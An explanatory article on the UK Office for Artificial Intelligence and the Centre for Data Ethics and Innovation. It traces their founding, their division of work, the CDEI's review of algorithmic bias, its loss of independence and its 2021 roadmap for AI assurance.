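# The UK Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

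## Why the government set up two bodies and how it divided their work

The UK government set up the Office for Artificial Intelligence (the Office for AI, or the Office) and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018. The Office was a civil service unit that coordinated and delivered government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The CDEI was an advisory committee, with an independent board and a staff of civil servants, that advised ministers on how to govern data and AI. Both lost their separate names in February 2024, when the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The government split up that unit's work in January 2025 and abolished the unit's parent department in July 2026.

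### Origins

The case for the CDEI was about public trust in the use of data. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) traced the idea to a commitment on data ethics in the Conservative Party's 2017 manifesto, and to calls for a new governance body from the Royal Society and the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society and a House of Commons committee. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, promised money for it in the Autumn Budget of 2017, and the Budget document described it as a "world-first advisory body". Ministers also gave the centre an economic purpose before the Office for AI existed. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) recorded that it would work with government, regulators and industry to "lay the foundations for AI adoption".

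The Office and the related AI Council came out of industrial policy. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti published a government-sponsored review of how to grow the British AI industry. According to the AI Council's *AI Roadmap* (2021), they recommended a council to promote growth and coordination in the sector. A month later the government's Industrial Strategy, its plan for raising productivity, named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges". The subject concerned both the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which handled digital policy, and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which handled industrial policy. Early in 2018 the two departments advertised for a deputy director to run a joint Office for AI, on a salary of £65,000 to £80,000, as Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on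 AI personnel* reported. At the same time the government was looking for a chair for an interim CDEI.

Ministers joined the two strands on 26 April 2018 in the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry and universities that the UK government (2018) valued at almost £1 billion. The *AI Sector Deal* (2018) provided for all three bodies. The AI Council would be a forum where leaders from industry, academia and government could agree on problems and how to address them. The Office would be a "delivery body" that implemented the deal and the government's wider AI strategy. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reported that the Office would also create that strategy. The CDEI would be responsible for safe and ethical innovation. The Office had to report regularly to the Council, and ministers would question it on its progress in "challenge sessions".

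The deal called for all three bodies to exist, and for the Council to have held its first meeting, by the end of June 2018. The Office met that deadline, and that month it joined its two parent departments in responding to a House of Lords report. The CDEI did not have a board until November. The Council took longest. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), a progress report from July, lists the Council's members but puts its first meeting in the future, so for about its first year the Office was secretariat to a council that had not met.

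### The division of work

In June 2018 Matt Hancock, the secretary of state at DCMS, opened a 12-week consultation on the CDEI that briefly set out each body's role. The CDEI would supply "independent, expert advice" on the measures needed for safe and ethical innovation. The AI Council would bring together leading figures from industry and academia to provide strategic leadership, promote the sector's growth and see that the Sector Deal's commitments were kept. The Office, staffed by civil servants, would serve the Council, lead coordination on AI within government, help deliver the deal and develop the AI Grand Challenge.

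The UK government never fully explained why advice and delivery needed separate bodies. The closest it came was to insist that the CDEI had to be independent and credible from the outset. A unit carrying out a deal with the AI industry could hardly have claimed to be a neutral judge of how to govern that industry. This is an inference, but it fits how ministers described the two bodies.

The CDEI had three functions. Under "analyse and anticipate" it would commission research, consult the public, watch for new technologies and review existing rules for gaps. Under "agree and articulate best practice" it would work with companies, public services and regulators on standards, codes of conduct and training. Under "advise on the need for action" it would recommend changes in law, regulation or guidance to ministers, and give expert help to regulators. One topic could involve all three functions.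 For example, respondents to the consultation suggested automated recruitment. The CDEI might study whether equality law already dealt with software that sifts job applications unfairly, then agree good practice with employers and suppliers, and finally tell ministers if that was not enough.

The CDEI would not regulate anything. Britain already had regulators for most of the activities that AI touched, and the UK government thought any new powers should probably go to them. It also argued that what needed governing was often a particular application, such as algorithms in financial trading, rather than the underlying technology. Respondents generally agreed. Roger Taylor, the CDEI's first chair, made the argument more bluntly to MPs in February 2019, in evidence published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019).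 He said that a financial regulator is responsible for the financial system whether people or machines run it, and that you cannot separate out the machine part and give it to somebody else.

That seems right for finance but is less persuasive where no strong regulator exists. Taylor himself told the committee that AI for sorting CVs got less scrutiny than AI in criminal justice. The CDEI could point out such a gap but had to rely on others to close it.

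Over 100 organisations and individuals replied to the consultation, and the government published its formal response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), in November. It made what it called limited changes, two of which narrowed the CDEI's terms of reference. Under the June draft, the CDEI might have set "high-level ethical principles" for the use of data and AI, and worked with others to develop legal frameworks. The final version dropped both tasks and had the CDEI "identify and assess" frameworks for sharing data, which moved its role a step from writing rules towards commenting on them.

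Even after this trimming, the CDEI's terms of reference were close to the Office's remit. In a footnote to the November response, the UK government said the Office's mission was to "drive responsible and innovative uptake of AI technologies" by engaging organisations, fostering growth and delivering recommendations on data, skills and adoption. The CDEI would work on the same subjects by assessing ways of sharing data, advising on training for people who used data, and identifying best practice for responsible use. It also had to consider how its advice would affect Britain's attractiveness to investors. The main difference was that the Office worked for ministers on an agreed programme, while the CDEI was there to give an independent opinion, chiefly about governance.

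### Status, staff and money

The two bodies were more alike in formal status than the word "independent" suggests. The CDEI staff and budget figures below come from the review it published of its first two years (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021).

| | Office for AI | CDEI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Joint unit of two government departments | Advisory committee of DCMS, not a separate legal entity |
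| Sponsor | DCMS and BEIS | DCMS |
| Who staffed it | Civil servants | DCMS civil servants, with secondees and outside advisers, under an independent board |
| To whom it answered | Ministers, with regular reports to the AI Council | The secretary of state for DCMS, through the chair |
| Main task | Coordinate AI policy within government, deliver the Sector Deal, serve the AI Council | Advise government on the governance of data and AI |
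| Powers | Implementation and coordination on behalf of ministers | Advice only |
| Staff | Not stated by the UK government in its 2019 progress report | 3 in 2018; 46 in 2021 |
| Annual budget | Not stated in the same report | £2.5m in 2019/20; £4.5m in 2021/22 |

It is impossible to say which body was larger without a headcount or a budget for the Office. The Sector Deal's nearly £1 billion came from government, industry and universities and was for research, skills and business support, not the Office's running costs.

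The CDEI began very small. The government had set aside £9 million for it, which a member of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee understood to cover the three years to 2020–21. Taylor told the committee that the CDEI would need more than its current budget to work on all the issues the public might expect. Its annual budget was four-fifths higher in 2021–22 than in 2019–20.

Both bodies had civil servants on their staff and DCMS funded the CDEI, so the CDEI's independence rested largely on its board. Ministers promised to give the CDEI a legal basis in an Act of Parliament later. In the meantime, they undertook to respond to its substantive recommendations within six months, while its chair had to agree each year's work programme with the secretary of state.

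### Warnings about duplication

In April 2018, before the new bodies had properly started, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence warned of institutions "overlapping and conflicting with one another". It wanted the Office to write a national policy framework for AI and to coordinate the work of the CDEI, the AI Council, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the GovTech Catalyst, a team that helped technology firms sell to government. It also wanted the new bodies to agree their work programmes with one another every quarter.

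Ministers replied in June in the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). Their answer to this group of recommendations was almost entirely about the Turing Institute's support for the Office's coordinating role and the institute's international plans, funding and staffing. It did not address the quarterly agreement. Elsewhere in the reply, ministers made the boundary between the two bodies less clear. They agreed with the Lords that the Office and the CDEI should together look for gaps in existing regulation, but the consultation of the same month made this search central to the CDEI's own first function.

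Some respondents to that consultation similarly complained about the growing number of organisations working on data and AI. Many urged the CDEI to work closely with the others, including the Office and the AI Council, and to avoid duplicating their work. Respondents also worried that the same companies, charities and researchers would probably have to deal with all three new bodies. They therefore wanted the CDEI to explain its role in relation to the Office and the Council, and those two to explain theirs in relation to the CDEI.

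The UK government accepted half of this. It asked the CDEI to publish a strategy by spring 2019 setting out how it would work with other organisations, including the AI Council and the Office. It did not ask the Office to do the same.

All of these were outsiders' worries about a plan, not evidence of a quarrel between the two bodies. Taylor's hearing in February 2019 contains no sign of a quarrel either. An MP asked him whether it would be better to have so many organisations "under one roof", but the question was about the Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and society, and did not mention the Office.

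### The CDEI's answer in 2019

The CDEI published its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* on time, in March 2019. The strategy briefly discusses the Office and the AI Council, naming them as parts of government with which the CDEI would work particularly closely. The CDEI said that the Office and the Council were responsible for developing the AI sector as a whole. It shared their aim of promoting innovation, but its own focus was ethics and governance, so it would advise them where promoting AI raised ethical or governance questions.

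This was clear enough in principle but lacked practical detail. The strategy raised the possibility of published memoranda of understanding with some partners but did not promise one with the Office, and it gave no procedure for deciding which body should lead on a shared subject. As a general safeguard, the CDEI's list of questions for choosing projects included whether anyone else was, or should be, working on the issue.

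The work programme for 2019/20, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) published the same month, mentions neither the Office nor the Council. It allotted about a quarter of the CDEI's resources to each of two reviews, on online targeting and on bias in algorithms, 15% to mapping risks and opportunities, 10% to short projects on live issues and 5% to preparing a report on the state of data governance.

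The strategy gave only one example of cooperation, data trusts, which are legal structures in which an independent steward looks after data that several organisations want to share. In June 2018 ministers had said that the Office, the CDEI and the Council would create these together, but in practice the Office and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, worked with the Open Data Institute on three pilots. These dealt with the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. The CDEI advised the Office on the ethical and governance questions, so in this case the two bodies kept closely to the consultation's division between delivery and advice.

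Other work from the first year fits that division less neatly. According to the July 2019 progress report, the Office published a guide to using AI in the public sector with the Government Digital Service, and was developing guidelines for buying AI systems with the World Economic Forum. This guidance could equally have come under the CDEI's second function, best practice. The AI Council also planned to gather experts on several topics, and the UK government listed "data and ethics" first. Two members of the CDEI's board, Patricia Hodgson and Kriti Sharma, also sat on the Council, so it could get advice on what the CDEI was doing.

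## The CDEI as adviser: its review of algorithmic bias and its independence

The CDEI gave its most formal advice in two large reviews. One examined algorithmic bias, meaning unfair differences in how a computer-aided decision process treats groups of people. The government announced this review in the October 2018 Budget, the CDEI published it in November 2020, and ministers responded in July 2021.

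### From commission to publication

Ministers had a large say in the review's subject. The government had proposed six themes for the CDEI in 2018, and two of them, targeting and fairness, stood out as urgent. The CDEI agreed and then settled the exact topics with the government, as it explained when it published its interim reports in July 2019. It then gathered evidence, reported on progress and made formal recommendations. The government had added the six-month deadline for its replies after respondents to the 2018 consultation asked for quick answers.

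The interim report on bias was mostly a plan of work. *CDEI publish interim report on algorithmic bias in decision-making*, by the technology trade association techUK, described a phased approach that began with policing, moved on to financial services and recruitment, and left local government until autumn 2019. The CDEI asked whether organisations had the data to detect bias, what statistical tools could reduce it, and who should check these systems. In the interim version of its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, it took the provisional view that well-designed algorithms could reduce human bias, but that they might entrench it without proper oversight.

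The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which was delayed by Covid-19, drew on an academic literature survey, an open call for evidence, interviews with banks and recruitment firms, and technical work by the company Faculty. The Centre also commissioned public polling and research on policing from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a think tank. Before the August 2020 row over exam grades, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to help make decisions about them. By October, 62% knew, and disagreement with the practice in principle had risen from 19% to 23%, a smaller change than the headlines might have suggested.

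### What the CDEI found in four sectors

The CDEI thought human bias already in the data was perhaps the largest cause of biased algorithms. If a company has mostly hired men and trains a model on its staff records, the model may favour men. Deleting sex or race from the data does not fix this, because other facts can stand in for them, as postcode can for race. The CDEI was much less sure that algorithms were worse than the people they replaced. It therefore wanted organisations to check the whole decision, including what staff did with the algorithm's output.

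The CDEI's review found few algorithmic tools in use in policing. Twelve of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using or developing software to predict where crime would happen, and Durham's force had a tool that classified people by how likely they were to offend in the next two years. The CDEI knew of no evidence that any British police algorithm was racially biased, but it had good reason to worry about the data. Home Office figures showed that officers were 9.7 times more likely to stop and search black people than white people. If a force uses arrest records to decide where to send officers, the officers may make more arrests there, and those arrests then go into the data for the next version of the model. There was no national guidance, and a senior officer told RUSI that the result was "a patchwork quilt".

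Nobody knew how many councils used such tools. The Guardian had found that at least 140 of 408 councils had relevant software contracts. When researchers at Cardiff University sent freedom of information requests, a fifth were delayed or went unanswered. Councils had lost £16 billion of funding in a decade, and many hoped to save money by stepping in early, for example with families at risk. Bristol's system combined 35 datasets, from school attendance to domestic abuse records. The CDEI warned that council data was often poor, that some groups appeared in it more than others, and that models could make more mistakes about small groups. In child protection, the type of mistake matters a great deal, because a council might miss a child in danger or investigate a family without cause.

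Financial firms had long experience of statistical scoring, and most banks made credit decisions using fairly simple methods that they could explain. But many firms held little data on characteristics such as ethnicity, so they could not tell whether outcomes differed between groups, and the CDEI concluded that the extent of bias in the sector was still unclear. It also ran an online experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. On average, participants moved twice as much money away from banks with loan algorithms when they learned that the algorithms used social media data or stand-ins for sex or ethnicity. The CDEI thought the Financial Conduct Authority was already showing leadership and made no recommendation specific to finance.

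Recruiters collected more of this data but had less guidance on what to do with it. One company's model had treated the name Jared as a key sign of a successful applicant. Many software suppliers tested their products against the American "four-fifths rule", which limits how far a protected group's success rate may fall below that of other groups, although it is not part of UK law. The CDEI also found that employers who used automated systems to reject applicants rarely offered them the human review that official data protection guidance called for.

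### Why "fair" has no single meaning

A human recruiter can leave fairness vague, but a programmer has to give the software an exact definition, and exact definitions conflict. The CDEI gave the example of a bank that could offer men and women the same chance of a loan, or offer the same chance to men and women on the same income. Men in Britain earn more on average, so a bank that favours higher earners cannot do both.

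In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay it, and in group B, 40 would. The bank relies on a credit score, and in both groups it refuses 10% of those who would repay and approves 10% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Would default | 20 | 60 |
| Approved, and would repay | 72 | 36 |
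| Approved, but would default | 2 | 6 |
| Total approved | 74 | 42 |

The two groups have equal error rates but different approval rates. If the bank lowers the pass mark for group B until it approves 74 people there too, at least 34 of the loans must go to people who would default, because only 40 people in that group would repay. That is 57% of the defaulters in group B, against 10% in group A. The bank could instead cut approvals in group A to 42, but it would refuse at least 38 of the 80 people who would repay, or nearly half, against 10% in group B.

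A better score would not remove the conflict. Suppose that in both groups the bank approves the same share *t* of the people who would repay and the same share *f* of those who would default. It then approves 80*t* + 20*f* people in group A and 40*t* + 60*f* in group B. The difference is 40(*t* − *f*), which is zero only if *t* equals *f*, in which case the score does not help the bank predict who will repay.

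Somebody therefore has to choose, and the CDEI's board argued that data scientists should not do so alone. For example, after cancelling the summer 2020 exams, governments across the UK combined teachers' assessments with a statistical adjustment meant to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. This was a reasonable way to treat year groups fairly, but critics said it was unfair to individual pupils, and the governments changed course.

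### What the CDEI recommended

The CDEI made 17 recommendations. It thought existing law left a lot of room to deal with bias, provided the government explained how the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination law, applied to algorithms. It did not ask for a new regulator or an Act of Parliament at that stage. Some organisations wrongly believed that data protection law stopped them from collecting data on race or sex to check for bias. Others could not tell whether a technical correction for bias would count as unlawful positive discrimination. If guidance did not solve these problems, the CDEI said, ministers should consider new regulations or amendments to the Act.

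The CDEI was more forceful about the public sector, where people usually cannot choose another provider. Recommendation 16 called for a "mandatory transparency obligation" on all public sector organisations whose algorithms had "a significant influence on significant decisions affecting individuals". They would have to publish how they decided to use an algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the overall decision and what they had done to ensure fair treatment. The obligation would cover a tool that rated people as high, medium or low risk, but not a chatbot that suggested web pages or software that printed a standard letter after an official had made the decision. The CDEI expected an exemption for national security, but thought publishing less detail would usually be enough to protect suppliers' trade secrets and stop fraudsters from gaming a system.

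One of the review's three independent advisers welcomed many of its conclusions but said it "does not go far enough", in *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), an article for the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body. The adviser blamed the terms of reference, which hinged on "bias", a word that people mainly associate with individual prejudice. This criticism is only partly fair, because the CDEI discussed historical inequality at some length, though it did leave out other kinds of unfairness, such as arbitrary decisions. The objection also shows a limit to the CDEI's independence, since it could write what it liked about bias but had agreed with ministers that bias would be the subject.

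### How the government replied

In February 2021 ministers told a House of Lords committee that they would respond to the review "in due course", as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) records. The six-month deadline for a response was 27 May. Oliver Dowden, the secretary of state, replied five weeks late, on 1 July, in the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021). He thanked Taylor, the outgoing chair, and said that progress had "already been made" on a number of the areas for action. An annex, the UK government's *Appendix A* (2021), gave details but did not address the recommendations one by one. The table lists some of the recommendations with the closest the government came to answering each.

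| What the CDEI recommended | What the government said in July 2021 |
|---|---|
| The Home Office should define who is responsible for data analytics in policing | Nothing |
| National guidance for councils on buying or building algorithmic tools | The Department for Education had commissioned the CDEI to write guidance, for children's social care only |
| Guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms | The equality regulator would publish guidance in September, but on the duties of bodies with public functions |
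| Wider access to official statistics for testing bias | Nothing |
| Compulsory transparency in the public sector | A pilot of transparency measures later in the year |
| Minimum ethical standards in the government's model contracts | A new purchasing system for AI included data ethics requirements |

Some of the progress had little to do with the review. Dowden cited the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which three regulators coordinate their work on digital markets, but the regulators had launched it in July 2020, four months before the review came out. The government also said that a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations would discuss how to take forward "the recommendations made in the report". It had used almost the same paragraph in February about the Lords committee's recommendations.

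The CDEI used two pieces of guidance from the Office for AI, on AI ethics and on buying AI, as starting points for its recommendations on transparency and contracts. In its reply, the UK government said the Office would, alongside the CDEI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, help train regulators, and would publish a National AI Strategy later in the year. The government did not mention the Office in connection with the transparency pilot.

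The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a new Cabinet Office team responsible for technology inside government, took on that work with the CDEI's help. The government neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a legal duty. The CDDO and the CDEI instead developed a standard template for public bodies to record which algorithmic tools they used and how, and commissioned the research company BritainThinks to ask the public what they would want to know. The template became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

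The standard was the review's clearest practical result, but its usefulness depends on public bodies filling in the template. Marion Oswald, who sat on the CDEI's advisory board from 2021 to 2023, praised it in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) and said it "deserves to be more widely known and adopted throughout the public sector". Because Oswald supported the standard, this comment suggests that uptake was still low nearly three years after the CDEI had asked for a mandatory duty. Officials were still directing readers to the review itself in January 2025, when they published the UK government's page *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

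### The CDEI's other advisory work

The CDEI's other large review, on online targeting, examined the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. It came out in February 2020 and contained the CDEI's first formal recommendations to government, according to *Response to Interim Report* (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2020), its submission to the competition regulator. The CDEI wanted a regulator to oversee these systems on social media, with powers to audit algorithms and to give researchers secure access to platforms' data.

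Ministers took about 17 months to publish a specific reply, the UK government's *Appendix B* (2021), though they had announced related policies in the meantime. This review probably had more influence on legislation than the one on bias, because DCMS was already preparing an online safety law. The CDEI believed the draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021 had adopted the "spirit" of its proposals, but the draft only required the regulator, Ofcom, to look into how to improve researchers' access.

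The CDEI also published the AI Barometer in June 2020, a survey of the opportunities, risks and governance problems of AI and data in five sectors. The survey's expert panel judged that in finance, regulators' inability to understand an algorithm was a significantly greater risk than a lack of openness towards customers.

### From independent adviser to government directorate

The UK government had called the promised Act of Parliament the most effective way to secure the CDEI's "long-term credibility, accountability and effectiveness". Most of those who commented agreed, and some suggested giving the CDEI the power to demand information. The government wanted to test the CDEI's functions first and needed to find parliamentary time. The Act was never passed, so ministers could change the CDEI's purpose or close its board without asking Parliament.

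The government set out a new purpose for the CDEI two months before the bias review appeared. Its National Data Strategy of September 2020 planned three future functions for the centre: monitoring AI, working with partners, and piloting and testing possible interventions. The CDEI's *Two year review* (2021) confirmed the new direction. It listed data sharing, public sector innovation and AI assurance (ways of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy) as priorities for the coming year, but did not mention the promised Act.

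Taylor gave a sensible reason for the change. He wrote that in 2018 people had been arguing about which principles should govern AI, and that by 2021 the harder problem was putting them into practice. Council staff had also told the CDEI that they found it difficult to turn theoretical frameworks into practical steps. By then the CDEI had worked on the Covid-19 contact tracing app and was helping Police Scotland with its governance of data and the Ministry of Defence with ethical principles for AI.

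Helping departments design projects weakened the CDEI's position as an outside critic, because it was then badly placed to criticise those projects in public. Ministers also did not have to reply within six months to advice given inside a project. Charities and academics had raised a similar worry in 2018, that the CDEI's links with business might stop it from challenging unethical practice. The two-year review contains no evidence that the CDEI softened its advice to please a partner, but outsiders would have found it hard to tell if it had.

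The CDEI's description of itself also changed. In the bias review, it called itself an "independent expert committee, led by a board of specialists". By September 2023, it said that it "leads the Government's work to enable trustworthy innovation". It also thanked its advisory board, whose terms had ended, and said that it would keep seeking expert views "in an agile way". Oswald called this "disbanding" and hoped that the CDEI would keep its distinct identity. She argued that governments needed expert and constructive "critical friends".

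In answer to a parliamentary question in March 2024, a month after the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the minister Julia Lopez said the unit would not get an advisory board. She said that it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and as such worked with a range of experts, including former board members (Lopez, 2024, *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). This is a weak reason, because civil servants had staffed the CDEI from the beginning and it had still had a board. Officials can get good advice by consulting experts when they choose, but those experts lack a board's standing to publish a report that ministers would rather not answer.

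## AI assurance: the CDEI's 2021 roadmap and the Office's policy

AI assurance became a core theme of the CDEI's practical work in 2021. The bias review had already pointed to a need for industry standards and professional services that could check algorithms. In December 2021 the CDEI published a plan for creating them, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, along with an extended version that gave fuller reasoning.

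### The problem and the model

The firm that builds an AI system usually knows most about it but also profits from selling it, so a buyer has reason to doubt what it says. The CDEI saw difficulties both in gathering reliable evidence about whether a system deserves trust and in presenting that evidence in a form that a buyer, a regulator or a member of the public can use. If either fails, people may trust a system that harms them or refuse one that would have helped. In a CDEI survey, over a fifth of the organisations that planned to introduce AI but had not yet done so named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier.

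The CDEI borrowed its model of assurance from accountancy. An audit involves three parties: the company responsible for the accounts, the auditor, and the people who rely on the auditor's opinion. It also requires an agreed subject, criteria for judging it, enough relevant evidence and a clear conclusion. In AI, the responsible party might be a developer, and the person relying on the result might be a manager buying the developer's software.

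The CDEI described a range of techniques, from those that rely on judgement about uncertain effects to those that give exact answers to narrow questions. The right-hand column of this table shows how each one applies to an invented product that ranks job applicants.

| Technique | What it involves | What it could examine in the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Predicting effects before use | Who might lose out if the employer relies on the ranking |
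| Impact evaluation | Studying effects after use | Whom the employer hired in the first year |
| Risk assessment | Looking for threats to the organisation itself | The chance of bad publicity |
| Bias audit | Checking data and results for unfair differences | Shortlisting rates for men and women |
| Compliance audit | Comparing conduct with internal rules or the law | How the employer handles applicants' data |
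| Certification | An independent body's statement that something meets a standard | How the developer manages its AI work |
| Conformity assessment | Testing, inspection or certification before a product goes on sale | Whether the tool matches its specification |
| Performance testing | Measuring results against numerical targets | How well the ranking predicts performance in the job |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proof that software meets a requirement | Whether changing only the applicant's name can change the score |

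Some of these were already in official use abroad. Canada's government, for example, required its departments to complete an impact assessment for their automated decision systems, with 48 questions about risks and 33 about ways to reduce them.

The CDEI thought no single technique was enough. Formal verification cannot guarantee that a system's results are fair, because fairness is not an exact property. Performance testing can show that software meets its requirements, but not that the requirements were sensible. The ranking tool, for example, might meet a requirement to predict a manager's hiring decisions very accurately even if the manager was prejudiced. The CDEI noted that most accidents involving software come from bad requirements rather than coding or testing errors.

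### One purchase

Suppose a chain of shops wants to buy this tool. In the CDEI's scheme, the chain's head of human resources is an "executive", who needs evidence from the developer before deploying the software and must then answer to the board and regulators for its use. The developer offers its own test results, but the head of human resources cannot judge them and so hires an independent auditor, who runs the tool on last year's applications. The tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 246 of 1,000 women.

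Whether the tool has passed depends on the criteria. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, which passes the American four-fifths rule but doesn't settle whether the tool passes in Britain. Another auditor might compare only men and women with similar experience and get a different answer. The CDEI thought the person relying on the assurance had to set the criteria or at least agree with them. It also said that AI "auditing" without common standards was closer to advice, since so much depended on the auditor's judgement. A developer paying for its own audit could choose the auditor with the easiest test.

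The audit might stop before this point. Developers may refuse to let outsiders examine their models for fear of losing trade secrets. The chain may also lack the data on sex or ethnicity that a bias audit needs, because good privacy practice is to collect little personal data.

If the chain buys the tool, its recruiters need to know what results to expect, and applicants need to understand enough to exercise their rights. Outside researchers and journalists may find faults that the auditor missed. A standards body can define how to measure bias. An accreditation body can check that the auditor is competent, which the CDEI called "checking the checkers".

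Two regulators are also involved, the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies that break data protection law. The Commission has other legal routes against companies that break equality law but cannot fine them, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) pointed out. The prospect of a fine therefore gives companies in the chain a stronger reason to check their data handling than to check for bias.

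The CDEI also expected disputes over blame. A developer might say that it only supplies a tool and the buyer must use it properly, while the buyer might say that it paid for a tool that worked. The CDEI thought both could be responsible and would need more guidance to settle the matter.

### Six priorities

In 2021 few organisations bought AI assurance and few firms sold it. The CDEI set out six areas for action, which the table below summarises. It hoped to involve BCS, the professional body for computing, and ICAEW, which represents chartered accountants in England and Wales, as well as UKAS, the national accreditation body.

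| Area | Problem in 2021 | Who had to act | The CDEI's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Buyers cared mainly about risks to their reputation | Developers, buyers and users of AI | Publish a guide; build assurance into projects with police, councils and defence bodies |
| Market | New, fragmented and focused on developers' needs | Government, regulators and companies | Bring practitioners together to develop a full range of services |
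| Standards | Many competing efforts, often of little use for assurance | Standards bodies | Advise DCMS and the Office on an AI Standards Hub |
| Profession | No agreed way to qualify or accredit practitioners | Professional and accreditation bodies | Hold forums and explore pilots with UKAS, BCS and ICAEW |
| Regulation | Promising work by only some regulators | Regulators generally | Advise the Office on its white paper and DCMS on data protection |
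| Independent research | Weak links between researchers and industry | Companies, by giving researchers access | Help the two sides to coordinate |

The CDEI wanted standards bodies to begin with management processes and methods of measurement, because it is easier to agree on how to measure bias than on how much bias is acceptable. It took cyber security as a model for involving researchers, since companies in that field have clear procedures for outsiders to report flaws and sometimes pay them for doing so.

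The CDEI also took cyber security as its economic model. That industry employed 43,000 people in Britain in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. The CDEI thought AI assurance could be worth "multiple billions" if it grew in the same way. It wanted a "thriving and effective" system within five years, by December 2026.

### How the Office and the CDEI shared the work

The roadmap fulfilled a commitment in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan that the Office published in September 2021. The strategy made the Office responsible for overall delivery and monitoring progress. The Office also had to write a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) on regulating AI, publish research on why companies adopt AI, and coordinate the government's assessment of long-term AI risks. The CDEI's only task with a deadline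 was to publish the roadmap within three months.

This was a change from 2018, when ministers presented the CDEI as their main adviser on governing AI. The Office would now work out how Britain should regulate AI, and the CDEI would advise it and develop one of the tools for carrying out the policy.

The two bodies seem to have worked together easily. The CDEI adapted its blog post *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021) from an article for a magazine that the Office had published alongside the strategy. In the post, the CDEI said it would work with the Office to "embed AI assurance" in the coming white paper.

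The CDEI published its roadmap on time, but the Office's white paper, due in early 2022, was not published until March 2023. The CDEI was therefore trying to build a market for checking AI before the government had decided what many of the checks should be for. In the strategy, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had left three main options open: removing some existing rules, leaving AI to each sector's regulators, or adding principles or rules that applied across sectors.

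In July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published an outline of its thinking that combined the last two. It proposed six principles on safety; security and reliability; transparency; fairness; legal responsibility; and people's ability to contest decisions. Regulators would interpret these for their own sectors, and the principles would have no basis in law at first. The department gave assurance one paragraph, in which it credited the CDEI with showing the need for assurance and described it as a complement to regulation.

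The department said that AI should not make arbitrary decisions about, for example, job applications, but it left each regulator to define fairness and decide when it mattered. For the chain of shops, this meant that the auditor still had no British threshold to compare with the 82%.

Assurance was more prominent in the white paper itself, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. One of its seven parts, about three pages long, was on "tools for trustworthy AI", and responses went to an Office email address. In June 2023 the CDEI followed it with a portfolio of assurance techniques, which collected examples from organisations already using them and matched these to the white paper's principles. The examples could help a company see what an audit looked like in practice, but they were not standards and did not specify which test a product had to pass.

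In *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), a blog post on industry's views a year after the roadmap, the CDEI described a strong assurance industry as a key part of getting "light-touch" governance right. Assurance helped ministers argue that Britain could manage without an AI law, since private firms would do some of the checking.

### What became of the plan

In February 2024, the month the CDEI was renamed, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published introductory guidance on assurance for organisations new to the subject. Later that year, the UK government published a study of the assurance market. It found that supply and demand were both below their potential, and that many prospective customers did not understand the risks of AI, the rules that applied to them or the value of assurance. The CDEI had described a similar lack of understanding in 2021.

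The market had nevertheless become substantial. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies and estimated their gross value added in 2024 at £1.01 billion, about a quarter of what cyber security contributed in 2019. But the total covers more than independent auditors, and DSIT said that third-party firms were a fairly small part of the market and faced numerous barriers. The CDEI had wanted independent verification above all, because it thought developers' and buyers' own checks would often not be convincing enough.

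Official forecasts for 2035 differ widely. According to the 2024 study, the market could exceed £6.53 billion, which would require growth of about 18% a year from the 2024 figure. In 2025 ministers gave a figure of £18.8 billion, which would require about 30% a year. Both forecasts are conditional, and the larger one depends on Britain overcoming the barriers to widespread use of AI, so it is better read as a hope for AI adoption than as a forecast of what assurance policy could achieve.

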